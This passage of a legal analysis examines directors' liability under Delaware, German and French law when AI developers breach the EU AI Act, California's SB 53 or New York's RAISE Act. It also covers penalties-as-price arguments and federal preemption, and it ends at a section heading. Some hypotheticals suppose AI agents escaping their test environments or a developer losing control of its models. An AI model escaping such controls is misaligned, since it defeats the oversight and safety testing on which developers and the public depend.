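If the Commission fined a Delaware developer $600 million and its shareholders sued the directors to recover the money, a Delaware judge would have to decide whether breaking EU law counts as breaking the law under the directors' duty of loyalty. No Delaware decision appears to have settled this, partly because suits over misconduct abroad usually also allege a violation of American law.

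In Metro Communication (2004), a dispute involving alleged bribes to Brazilian officials, the Court of Chancery wrote that managers may not run a business illegally even if they believe doing so will be profitable. Federal law also prohibits American companies from bribing foreign officials, so a court can apply this principle to such bribery without deciding whether a violation of Brazilian law would be enough on its own.

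A 2016 case about the chip designer Qualcomm, Melbourne Municipal Firefighters' Pension Trust Fund v. Jacobs, comes closer. After Qualcomm agreed to pay about $975 million to end a Chinese antitrust investigation, shareholders alleged that its directors had ignored red flags, including earlier orders from the Korean and Japanese competition authorities. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the complaint did not show bad faith by the directors, who had followed the disputes while the company contested the regulators' conclusions. The judge considered the foreign orders as possible red flags, but because the claim failed anyway, the ruling leaves open whether a breach of foreign law alone could support liability.

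The rest is inference from statutes and general principles. Delaware's rules on lawful business and exculpation, and the Disney definition of bad faith, do not specify which jurisdiction's laws count. The AI Act clearly applies to an American developer that sells in Europe, and an EU fine costs the company as much as a US fine of the same size.

A Delaware judge might still hesitate to treat every violation of foreign law as disloyalty. If a foreign government ordered an AI company to hand over dissidents' conversations, a court would probably not call directors disloyal for refusing. It would also be unlikely to punish them for obeying an American law that conflicted with a European one. Such a conflict is conceivable, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

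These concerns are weak for Article 55. No American law forbids a developer to test its models, limit their dangers or report serious incidents, and California already requires planning for similar risks. Directors who object to the EU's rules can also keep a model off the European market, which is a lawful business decision. A court would therefore probably treat a knowing breach of Article 55 like a knowing breach of a domestic safety law. If it did not, the fine would count as a business risk under the oversight duty, and the shareholders would face the same obstacle as those in SolarWinds.

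Even a court that accepted foreign law would have to establish what that law required, often with experts' help. The best European evidence for shareholders would be a final decision identifying the breach, together with later board minutes showing that the directors knew of the decision and let the conduct continue.

### What signing the Code changes for directors

Signing the Code does not make its terms positive law, so a signatory that misses one breaches Article 55 only if it also fails to meet the underlying duty by other means. For example, a developer could decide that its own method of measuring loss-of-control risk is better than the Code's and explain this to the AI Office. Its directors could approve that choice in good faith.

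Shareholders would still have a stronger case than in SolarWinds, because the Code explains how to satisfy a binding rule. If directors learn that the company has abandoned the Code's safeguards against weapons misuse without replacing them, they have been warned of a probable breach of Article 55. Clovis was in a similar position with its trial protocol, although an AI developer has more freedom to substitute another method.

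Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can also make a company's commitments legally binding if the company offers them during an investigation. If OpenAI or Anthropic ended its case by promising stronger test environments and the Commission made the promise binding, the company would have a specific legal duty for its board to monitor, and there would be little room to dispute whether that duty covered testing.

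Signing the Code can have a more immediate effect in California, where a developer's framework must cover international standards. If the company commits in its framework to following the Code's rules on outside evaluation, the state's attorney general can enforce that commitment, even though the EU treats the Code as voluntary. A company commits to much less if it only lists the Code as a document it considered.

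A signatory to the EU code of practice may have told the AI Office that its audit committee oversees systemic risk, and may have said the same in its California framework. If the committee's minutes for the following year never mention the subject, a shareholder bringing a reporting-system claim could show that the directors neglected a task the company had publicly given them. Developers that haven't signed will have made fewer such promises, but their boards still need to know what alternative means of compliance the company would offer the Commission.

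## Directors' duty to obey the law in Germany and France

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in Germany and France, so judges there, unlike a Delaware judge, would not have to decide whether breaking it counts as breaking the law. Directors in both countries can also owe their company damages for carelessly letting it break the law, while shareholders in Delaware must prove bad faith.

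### The German legality duty

A German stock corporation (AG) has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires members of the management board to exercise "the due care of a prudent manager", in the English translation published by juris.

German lawyers derive a legality duty (Legalitätspflicht) from this standard. Fleischer (2014), in *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten im Praxistest*, explains that board members must make sure the company obeys all laws that apply to it and must organize their areas of responsibility so that employees obey those laws too. On the prevailing view, a company's breach of law toward outsiders is also a breach of the managers' duty to the company.

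The business judgment rule in Section 93 protects only "an entrepreneurial decision" that a manager reasonably believes to be well informed and in the company's interest. Whether to obey a binding law is not such a decision. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) treats a company's use of AI as a business decision, while Freshfields' *AI, boardrooms and the law* stresses that no gain in efficiency justifies using AI in breach of binding rules. Likewise, a developer's management board may choose which models to build and which lawful methods to test them with, but it may not skip an assessment the AI Act requires.

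Managers have more protection when the law is unclear, though less than in Delaware. In its 2011 ISION decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed managers to rely on legal advice only if they had given all the facts to an independent, qualified adviser and checked that the answer was plausible. An honest but careless reading of Article 55, which sets out the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, would therefore not protect a manager.

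A recent Frankfurt case shows how little fault German law can require. A listed company published a half-year report without the required management statement vouching for its accuracy. According to Haufe's *Regress von Unternehmensgeldbußen gegenüber Geschäftsleitern*, the company's internal departments, supervisory board and auditor all missed the omission. The financial regulator fined the company €290,000, and the appeal court held the company's only management board member liable for the fine. The court allowed a further appeal. A Delaware oversight claim based on a similar mistake would have almost no chance.

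### The duty to detect threats to the company

Under section 91, the management board must set up a monitoring system to give early warning of developments that threaten the company's survival. Listed companies must also have internal control and risk management systems that are suitable and effective for their business and risks.

The rule on threats to survival weakens the distinction between legal and business risk that Delaware law depends on. A catastrophe caused by a model could bankrupt its developer through injury claims, or lead regulators to withdraw its main product. If the developer is an AG, its managers have a legal duty to watch for that danger even if no AI statute covers it. They do not have to eliminate the danger, and they may still take lawful risks. But a board with no system for detecting a loss of control over its models would have trouble describing the lack of one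 as a mere business choice.

Section 90 requires the management board to report important events to the chair of the supervisory board, who must tell the other members by their next meeting. An escape by a company's AI agents would probably count as an important event if it threatened the business, whether or not the company had to report it to a regulator. Any member can also demand a report to the full supervisory board.

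### Siemens v. Neubürger

The best-known judgment on these duties concerns bribery at the engineering group Siemens. Employees had kept slush funds and later used sham consulting contracts to disguise bribes. The management board repeatedly received reports of bribery abroad and of weaknesses in the compliance system, but did not do enough about them. Siemens was fined €201 million and €395 million in Germany, and paid an American law firm about €13 million to investigate.

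In January 2008, Siemens's supervisory board demanded compensation from members of the management board, and nine settled. Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a member from 1998 to 2006 and the head of finance, denied any breach and refused to settle for €4 million. Siemens sued him for €15 million.

On December 10, 2013, Munich Regional Court I awarded Siemens the full €15 million. Of this, €12.85 million was for the American lawyers and €2.15 million was for money Siemens had paid to a recipient in Nigeria under a suspect consulting contract.

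The court found that Neubürger had not done enough to investigate known violations, stop them and discipline the employees responsible. It also found that he had waited too long, until November 2004, to ask about the results of audits ordered that summer. The management board had never ordered a central record of consulting contracts, although such contracts were being used to conceal the bribes.

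Neubürger argued that he had been unable to persuade his colleagues to improve the system. The court answered that he should have objected to their inaction and, if necessary, gone to the supervisory board. Managers may delegate particular tasks, including to a compliance officer, but the whole management board remains responsible for ensuring that the system works. Schulenburg reports in *Increased liability for board members* that the same court again addressed managers' duty to supervise one another in a 2024 ruling about the failed payments company Wirecard.

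Boeing's directors won in Delaware in 2026 partly because management was still working on the manufacturing problems it had reported to them. A Munich court, however, found that a slow and incomplete response was enough for liability. Managers of an AI developer who repeatedly heard that agents had escaped their test environments would therefore need to do more than show that someone was working on the problem.

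The Munich court also made causation easier to prove. It assumed that effective controls would have prevented employees' violations, so Siemens did not have to prove how they would have stopped each bribe. Fleischer supports easing the company's burden when controls are missing or plainly inadequate, but not when the system basically works. He argues that easing it in the latter case would undermine managers' discretion over how to design the system.

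The judgment has been influential, but it came from a trial court. Neubürger appealed, and the parties settled before the Federal Court of Justice could rule, according to Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards*.

### Profitable violations and recoverable losses

The Munich court gave no weight to the argument that Siemens could win business in some corrupt markets only by paying bribes. The legality duty limits what managers may do in pursuit of profit, so profit cannot justify breaching it. In a 2025 case about a steel cartel, the Federal Court of Justice likewise noted that a manager can breach their duty even if the company benefits economically, according to CMS's *Board liability for antitrust fines?* (2025).

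Profit can still reduce what the manager owes, because damages compensate the company for a loss. Of the €596 million in fines against Siemens, all but €1.25 million was meant to take away gains from the bribery. Fleischer notes a widespread view that a company cannot recover that part from its managers, since it would never have made the money lawfully. CMS says that even those who think companies can recover fines from managers would subtract the company's financial gains from its loss. If an AI developer earned €80 million by releasing a model unlawfully early and lost €50 million as a result, its managers might have breached their duty but owe nothing. The supervisory board could still dismiss them if the breach was serious enough.

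It is also uncertain whether a company can recover the punitive part of an EU fine from its manager. The Federal Court of Justice doubted that German law prevents a company from recovering a cartel fine in this way, but asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law does. *Execs' own liability for corporate antitrust offenses occupies top EU court* (Comte, 2026) reports that the European Commission and the German government argued at a June 2026 hearing for keeping liability with companies. According to Gorrissen Federspiel's *Kan virksomheder sende konkurrencebøder videre til ledelsen?* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the court, later agreed that a company should not recover even part of such a fine, because this would weaken its deterrent effect.

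His opinion concerns competition law. But the AI Act also requires fines on model developers to be effective and dissuasive, so the same reasoning could protect managers from having to repay those fines. They could still face other claims. In the cartel case, the Federal Court of Justice considered investigation costs, legal defense costs and losses from customers' claims recoverable.

### French directors' liability

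Under article L. 225-251 of the French Commercial Code, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L225-251*, the directors and chief executive of a société anonyme (SA), the standard French public company, can be liable to the company or to third parties. The grounds are breaches of the laws and regulations applicable to SAs, breaches of the company's articles, and "misconduct in their management". If several of them contributed to the same harm, the court decides each one's share.

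A breach of the AI Act most naturally counts as misconduct in management. The category for laws "applicable to public limited companies" appears to cover rules specific to that type of company, such as how it calls meetings or issues shares, whereas the AI Act applies to model developers whatever their legal form. A claimant could argue that the Act applies to an SA that develops models, but that reading would bring every law into the category and make the reference to the company's form pointless.

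The classification affects what the claimant must prove. Breaking a company-law rule is itself the wrongdoing the article describes. For misconduct in management, the claimant must show both that the company broke the AI Act and that its directors managed it badly. Bad management is easy to show if the directors knowingly approved the breach. If an employee concealed it, the claimant would have to show that the directors supervised the company poorly. Ordinary negligence can be enough, and the claimant must also prove loss and causation.

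France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held in 2010 that each board member who takes part in a wrongful decision, even by abstaining, is individually at fault unless he proves that he acted prudently and diligently, for example by opposing it. This ruling helps claimants when the whole board made the decision.

Some large French companies have separate management and supervisory boards, as in Germany. Managers are then liable on the same terms as directors of an SA. Members of the supervisory board are liable for their own faults but not for acts of management, according to French Business Law's *Article L225-257*. They can also be liable for managers' offenses if they knew about them and did not disclose them to the shareholders' meeting.

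In a 2003 case, the Cour de cassation held that a manager is personally liable to third parties only for a fault separable from his functions, meaning that he intentionally committed a particularly serious fault incompatible with the normal exercise of those functions. A person injured by an AI model would therefore usually sue the developer. She might be able to sue its directors personally if they had released the model knowing that it was likely to help someone commit mass murder.

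### A skipped risk assessment in three countries

Suppose a company is about to release a model with systemic risk. Article 55 requires an assessment, which would take another six weeks, but a rival is about to launch. The company releases the model without the assessment. The Commission later fines the company, which also pays lawyers to investigate.

If the directors approved omitting the assessment knowing that the law required it, they breached their duty under German and French law. A Delaware court would probably reach the same result. In Germany, approval by the supervisory board would not excuse the managers, and the supervisory board's members could be liable too.

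The three legal systems differ more if the head of research skipped the assessment and the directors never found out. German managers would have to prove that they had organized and supervised the work carefully. In France, the company or a shareholder would have to prove that the directors had not done so. In Delaware, a shareholder could bring only a reporting-system claim, which the directors would usually defeat.

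German law makes a breach easier to establish, but it gives small shareholders less power to sue. The supervisory board normally brings the claim, and a 1997 decision of the Federal Court of Justice generally requires it to pursue claims that are likely to succeed, unless the company has good reasons not to. Shareholders can force a suit by majority vote. Minority shareholders need a court's permission and must hold at least 1 percent of the share capital or shares with a nominal value of at least €100,000. They also need facts that justify a suspicion of dishonesty or a gross violation, so they may be unable to sue over carelessness that is enough for liability.

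In France, any shareholder of an SA can sue its directors on the company's behalf, and a shareholders' vote cannot extinguish the claim. But any damages go to the company, so a small investor has little reason to pay for the case.

| | Delaware | Germany (AG) | France (SA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Bad faith | Negligence | Negligence in management |
| Who must prove fault | The shareholder | Managers must prove they took due care | The claimant, but directors who joined in a wrongful board decision must prove they acted prudently |
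| Who can sue for the company | The board, or a shareholder who shows that asking it to sue would be futile | Normally the supervisory board, or a qualifying minority with a court's permission | The company or any shareholder |
| Outsiders' claims based on directors' duties | Generally none, though creditors of an insolvent company can sue on its behalf | Creditors the company cannot pay, usually only after a gross breach | Only for a serious, intentional fault separable from the director's functions |

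German managers may also pay far less than the damage they caused. Volkswagen agreed to accept €4.1 million from Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, for his part in the diesel emissions scandal, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million. Section 93 allows such settlements only after three years, and only if shareholders approve and holders of 10 percent of the capital do not record an objection. Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that a court has since found the shareholders' approval of the Stadler deal invalid.

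### Which developers these rules affect

Passador (2025) argues that the AI Act expands the responsibilities of directors, board secretaries, compliance officers and company lawyers. Article 55 places its obligations on the developer, so much of that expansion for directors comes from national company law. The applicable law therefore depends on where the company is incorporated, and the details depend on its legal form.

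Mistral, the leading French developer, was founded as a société par actions simplifiée (SAS), a more flexible form than the SA. Article L. 227-8 of the Commercial Code applies the SA's liability rules to an SAS's president and managers. But an SAS needs only a president, and its articles determine what other bodies it has. Members of a committee that only advises the president might not count as managers.

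Many German companies, including subsidiaries of foreign groups such as Google, are limited liability companies, or GmbHs. A separate statute has a similar rule making their managing directors liable to the company for damages if they breach their duties, and the 2025 cartel case involved claims under both rules. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with European customers mainly through Irish companies, whose directors are subject to Irish law.

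A local subsidiary that only sells or supports its parent's model does not usually have the developer's duties under Article 55. But Article 54 generally requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorized representative in the EU. If the parent appoints the subsidiary, the subsidiary must verify that the parent has met its systemic-risk duties. If it has reason to think the parent is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and tell the AI Office why. The managing director of a German subsidiary would breach his own legality duty if he knew that the parent had skipped its risk assessment but let the subsidiary keep the role and said nothing, even if he had no say in the model's release.

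## Whether a board may pay the penalty instead of complying

A large AI developer can pay far less in state penalties for breaking its own safety framework than it would spend following it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005 percent of that revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation is 0.015 percent. An EU fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, or eleven days' revenue.

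Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, but its framework promises an outside test that would take that month. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the company would still come out $49 million ahead by skipping the test. Delaware law does not let directors choose to skip the test and pay the penalty. But because the penalty is so small, shareholders may have little to recover from directors who do so anyway.

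### How the count changes the penalty

The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which neither state act defines. Suppose a developer releases three models without the outside test it promised in its framework. For each model, it publishes a false report that the test took place, and it corrects nothing for 90 days.

| What counts as a violation | Number | California maximum | New York maximum |
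|---|---|---|---|
| The policy of skipping tests | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each untested model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each skipped test and each false report | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each untested model, on each day | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

The New York figures hold only if every violation after the first counts as "subsequent," even when the attorney general brings them all in one suit. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier penalty, New York's maximums would match California's.

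Counting each day of a violation separately would make the state penalties comparable to an EU fine, but it is the hardest method to defend. The New York State Assembly text charges developers $1,000 "for each day" they fail to file a disclosure statement, so its drafters could have written a daily penalty for breaking a framework, but they did not. California's act contains no daily penalties.

Counting each skipped test and each false report as a separate violation is easier to justify, because both acts list breaking the framework and making false statements as separate grounds for a penalty. Counted this way, the New York maximum for all three releases would still be less than 0.1 percent of the developer's revenue. A court also has to set the penalty according to the violation's severity, so it might reach a similar total whichever way it counted.

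### The argument that a fine is a price

The law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the best-known case for treating fines as prices in a 1982 article on takeovers. They argued that the penalty for breaking an economic regulation shows how much legislators want companies to spend on obeying it. They concluded that managers may, and even should, break such a rule when the violation is profitable. They excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves from this argument.

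The argument has some logic if the penalty reflects the harm. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm on average and the state catches one violator in five. A $50 million penalty would then make companies pay, on average, for the harm they do. A company that still profited from the violation would gain more than other people lost.

SB 53's cap is too low to work this way. If skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected damage is $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for one violation, even before allowing for the chance that the state never finds out. Injury suits could make up some of the difference, but a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

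The cap's history also suggests that legislators were not trying to set the penalty to match the harm. Wharton's *SB 53* describes the cap as one of several concessions to industry that made the bill more likely to become law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or $300 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

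In *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998), the corporate law scholar Cynthia Williams rejected the idea of "law as price", which treats a fine as the price of breaking the law. She argued that when a legislature forbids something, it has made a democratic decision that companies should not do it, and a company that pays the fine and carries on substitutes its own decision. Her objection would apply even if legislators set every fine perfectly. New York's act does charge large developers a price for doing business in the state, in the form of a share of the new AI office's running costs. But the $1 million is a penalty for not following their frameworks, and the act does not let them choose to pay it instead.

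In *Corporate Disobedience* (2019), Elizabeth Pollman is more sympathetic to some lawbreaking. Companies sometimes defy laws that are outdated or badly suited to a new product, as ride-hailing companies did with taxi regulations, and the resulting dispute can lead to better laws. Corporate law condemns intentional violations without making an exception for such cases. Her argument gives an AI developer little excuse for breaking its framework, though, because a developer that considers a commitment outdated can change it without anyone's permission, and skipping a test in secret does not start a public debate.

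### Delaware's answer

Delaware courts have rejected the idea that directors may choose to break the law and have the company pay the fine. The 2006 Disney decision supplies the working definition of bad faith, which includes acting with intent to violate positive law and makes no exception for violations that benefit the company. The directors won that case, which concerned a severance package worth about $130 million for Disney's dismissed president, Michael Ovitz, rather than any lawbreaking.

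The Court of Chancery applied the principle to a dangerous business in the Massey litigation. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. The company had already pleaded guilty to criminal safety charges. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive, Don Blankenship, deliberately put coal production ahead of safety law, and that the independent directors made only a token effort to supervise him.

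In 2011, the shareholders asked the court to block Massey's merger with another coal company. Vice Chancellor Strine refused, but he thought their oversight claims would survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to see that the company obeys it.

Laster (2023), in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, explained how the principle applies when directors weigh legal risk. Walmart ran more than 5,000 pharmacies and had agreed in a settlement with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration to improve its controls on prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. The shareholders alleged that reports to the directors showed Walmart was not keeping this promise and could not do so before the settlement expired.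 They also alleged that the directors let the failure continue rather than spend more on compliance.

Laster described two kinds of advice a board might receive. In the first, lawyers believe that a project is lawful but warn that the regulator may disagree. The business judgment rule protects directors who go ahead on that advice. In the second, lawyers advise that the company is breaking the law and will probably continue to break it if the project proceeds, but that the regulators are too overworked to act and would settle cheaply. Directors who go ahead on that advice are acting in bad faith. An AI developer's directors would also be acting in bad faith if they skipped a promised test because the fine was only $1 million.

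Laster acknowledged that few boards put such reasoning in writing, so judges have to infer it from a pattern of conduct. He considered the most telling evidence to be steps that encourage, enable or profit from violations. Walmart allegedly pressed its pharmacists to fill prescriptions faster because the prescriptions brought customers into its stores. Laster let the claims about the settlement and the pharmacies proceed but dismissed those about Walmart's former business as a wholesale distributor of opioids.

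In October 2024, *Walmart, Execs Settle Chancery Opioid Suit For $123M* (Montgomery, 2024) reported that the Walmart case had settled before trial. The $123 million was about 4 percent of the $3.1 billion Walmart had agreed to pay to resolve opioid claims nationwide.

### The Meta settlement

A suit against the leaders of Meta, formerly Facebook, did reach trial. In 2012, the company accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requiring it to protect users' privacy. After the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data about tens of millions of users, the FTC accused Facebook of violating the order. In 2019, the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

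Shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other directors and officers had knowingly let the company violate the order. They also alleged that the board had agreed to have the company pay a larger penalty than necessary so that the FTC would not pursue Zuckerberg personally.

The shareholders sought more than $8 billion. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The defendants agreed to a $190 million payment to the company, a little over 2 percent of the sum sought. The settlement left the allegations undecided, so it is evidence of how much the defendants would pay to avoid a judgment but not of what Delaware law requires.

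The Meta and Walmart suits concerned commitments to a regulator rather than general rules of good conduct. Laster noted that Walmart's settlement contained specific, enforceable promises and a deadline for keeping them. An AI developer's framework can contain similar promises, although the developer chooses them and can withdraw them.

### Four decisions that can look alike

An AI developer may do less testing than outsiders expected because its directors knowingly broke the framework, read an unclear promise narrowly, changed the framework, or spent too little on safety staff. The public might not be able to tell which of these happened, but the directors' legal exposure differs greatly among them.

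Directors who knowingly break the framework are the most exposed, and promising to comply later may not protect them. In *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025), Regions Bank charged customers overdraft fees on purchases for which they had enough money when the bank approved them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank could have stopped sooner but continued for years while it looked for revenue to replace the fees.

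In November 2019, the Regions board received a draft complaint in which a former company lawyer called the practice illegal. The bank hired a law firm to investigate, and the audit committee's chair told the board in December that changes would come within 14 to 18 months. The fees continued until July 2021. McCormick allowed a red-flag claim to proceed, finding it reasonably conceivable that the directors had let the illegal practice continue so that the bank would have time to find other income. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal.

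Sidley's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* (2025) concludes from the ruling that hiring lawyers to investigate does not automatically protect a board that is slow to correct the problem. Boeing's management was working on errors that it could not eliminate overnight, but Regions could have stopped charging the fees. If an AI developer finds that the monitoring it promised in its framework is switched off, and it can restore it immediately, its directors should not wait until after a profitable launch.

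Directors take much less risk when they read an unclear promise in good faith, as the directors of Caremark found. Advice that falls between Laster's two examples is harder to judge. Lawyers might tell a board that a release probably violates the framework, but that the company has a respectable argument that it doesn't. Directors who honestly accept that argument are probably safe, because bad faith depends on what they intended, but those who think the release is illegal and want the argument only in case someone sues are not. Advice about the odds of a fine helps neither group, since it has no bearing on whether the release is lawful.

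Directors can avoid the question by openly weakening the framework before the company acts, which would be a business decision. In the $50 million launch example, the company would keep the $50 million and owe no penalty under SB 53, although it might lose customers' trust and its EU duties would not change. This lawful alternative makes a secret breach look worse, because the most obvious reason to choose the breach is to keep the public from finding out.

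Under-resourcing is the hardest of the four to classify, because every board limits what it spends on compliance. Suppose a developer's safety staff can carry out the framework's tests on two models each quarter, and the board approves five launches for the next quarter. If management tells the directors that three models will go untested, approving the schedule means approving the violations. If nobody tells them, they have made a poor budgeting decision, and a shareholder could bring only a reporting-system claim.

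Walmart allegedly failed in this way. The company wrote extensive compliance policies but, according to one of its employees, underfunded its work to keep drugs from being diverted to illegal use. Laster also cited an earlier case in which a board approved sales targets that the company could meet only by promoting a drug for unapproved uses. Boeing's production targets were different because management delayed increases when problems arose. A developer that postpones launches whenever its testers fall behind would have a similar defense.

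### What the company can recover from its directors

A shareholder who proves a knowing violation still has to prove how much the violation cost the company. A $1 million penalty alone would not justify years of litigation, so any substantial claim would have to include other losses. A developer that broke its framework might have to pay lawyers for an investigation and a defense, and it might lose contracts with customers who had relied on its safety commitments. It might also face an EU fine or a court order to stop offering a model.

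The amount the directors owe depends on whether the court subtracts the profits from the violation. Suppose the developer that launched a month early pays a $1 million penalty and $15 million in legal costs, and loses a contract that would have earned it $40 million. It loses $56 million in total, but the early launch also brought in $50 million. If the court subtracts that gain, the directors owe $6 million instead of $56 million.

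The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose work influences courts, would let directors subtract a transaction's gains from what they owe for the harm it caused, unless doing so is contrary to public policy. A Delaware judge might well refuse to let them subtract the profits of deliberate lawbreaking. Otherwise, the more a violation earned, the less directors would owe, and they might owe little for treating a fine as a price, which the law forbids.

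The Regions case raises the same problem. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga note in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that the shareholder wants the directors to personally repay the full $191 million the bank paid. Of that, $50 million was a penalty and about $141 million was redress for customers. The directors could argue that the bank really lost only the penalty and its legal costs, because the redress returned money it should never have collected. McCormick's ruling on the motion to dismiss did not settle how much they would owe.

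In Massey, Strine also thought the claims against the directors were worth far less than the $900 million to $1.4 billion in losses that the shareholders' expert attributed to the disaster. Some of the loss might have followed even if the directors had acted in good faith, and bad faith would be difficult to prove. He also recognized that a successful suit could hurt the company. For an AI developer, evidence that its directors knowingly broke its framework would help the attorney general argue for a severe penalty and help anyone the model had injured sue the company.

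The Delaware Court of Chancery eventually dismissed the Massey claims for an unrelated reason in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. After the merger closed, shareholders who had given up their Massey shares could no longer sue on the company's behalf. The right to sue normally passes to the buyer, which may have little interest in using it. Shareholders of an AI startup could lose their claims in the same way if a larger company acquired it.

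Even a modest award could matter a great deal to the directors, because Delaware's corporation statute does not let a company reimburse them for a judgment or settlement in a derivative suit. Insurance can cover a settlement, but policies commonly exclude deliberate lawbreaking once a final court ruling has established it. If six directors lost the $6 million claim, each might have to pay $1 million, the same amount their company, with $20 billion in revenue, had paid the state.

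## What federal preemption would do to the board's duty

Directors must not let their company break SB 53 and pay the fine, but they can ignore any duty that federal law has displaced. President Trump has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and members of Congress have proposed replacing the state laws with a federal one. By early December 2026, neither effort had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

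### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can specify which kinds of state law a statute preempts. Even if it does not, courts will find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate. A federal agency's rules can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them.

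An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It does not bind California's attorney general, and it cannot give the president a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has given him. Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the administration could not block state AI laws by order alone. He is right about this, though he runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against preemption.

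### The December 2025 order and its results

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband grants. Losing a grant might persuade a legislature to amend its law, but developers would have to obey the law until the legislature amended it.

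Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over the state's law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports its objection that Colorado made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promoted diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither regulates discrimination.

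xAI's own arguments are a greater threat to them. It claimed that Colorado's disclosure rules compelled speech and that the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders. The claim about borders fits SB 53 better than the RAISE Act, because SB 53 has no geographic limit, although the Supreme Court took a narrow view of such claims in a 2023 case about California's pork rules. Colorado replaced its law in May before any court ruled.

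In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a court would still have to agree. By the end of November, no court had ruled that a state AI law was preempted, either through the task force's work or on the FTC's theory. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

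State attorneys general have resisted the federal campaign. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also pushed back. California's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, has shown no sign of deferring to the federal government.

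### The bills in Congress

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to try again to restrict such laws. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a blueprint in which the White House argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but should keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers.

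On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that its wording could preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

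The midterm elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that she published a summary on November 19 but not the full text. If Congress does not pass her bill by early January, it will lapse and she will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

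A Senate draft by Republican Marsha Blackburn would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1 panel where Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one standard that companies could follow in all fifty states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Even some defenders of state regulation might therefore accept a federal law on the risks that SB 53 covers.

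### How much of SB 53 the FRONTIER Act would displace

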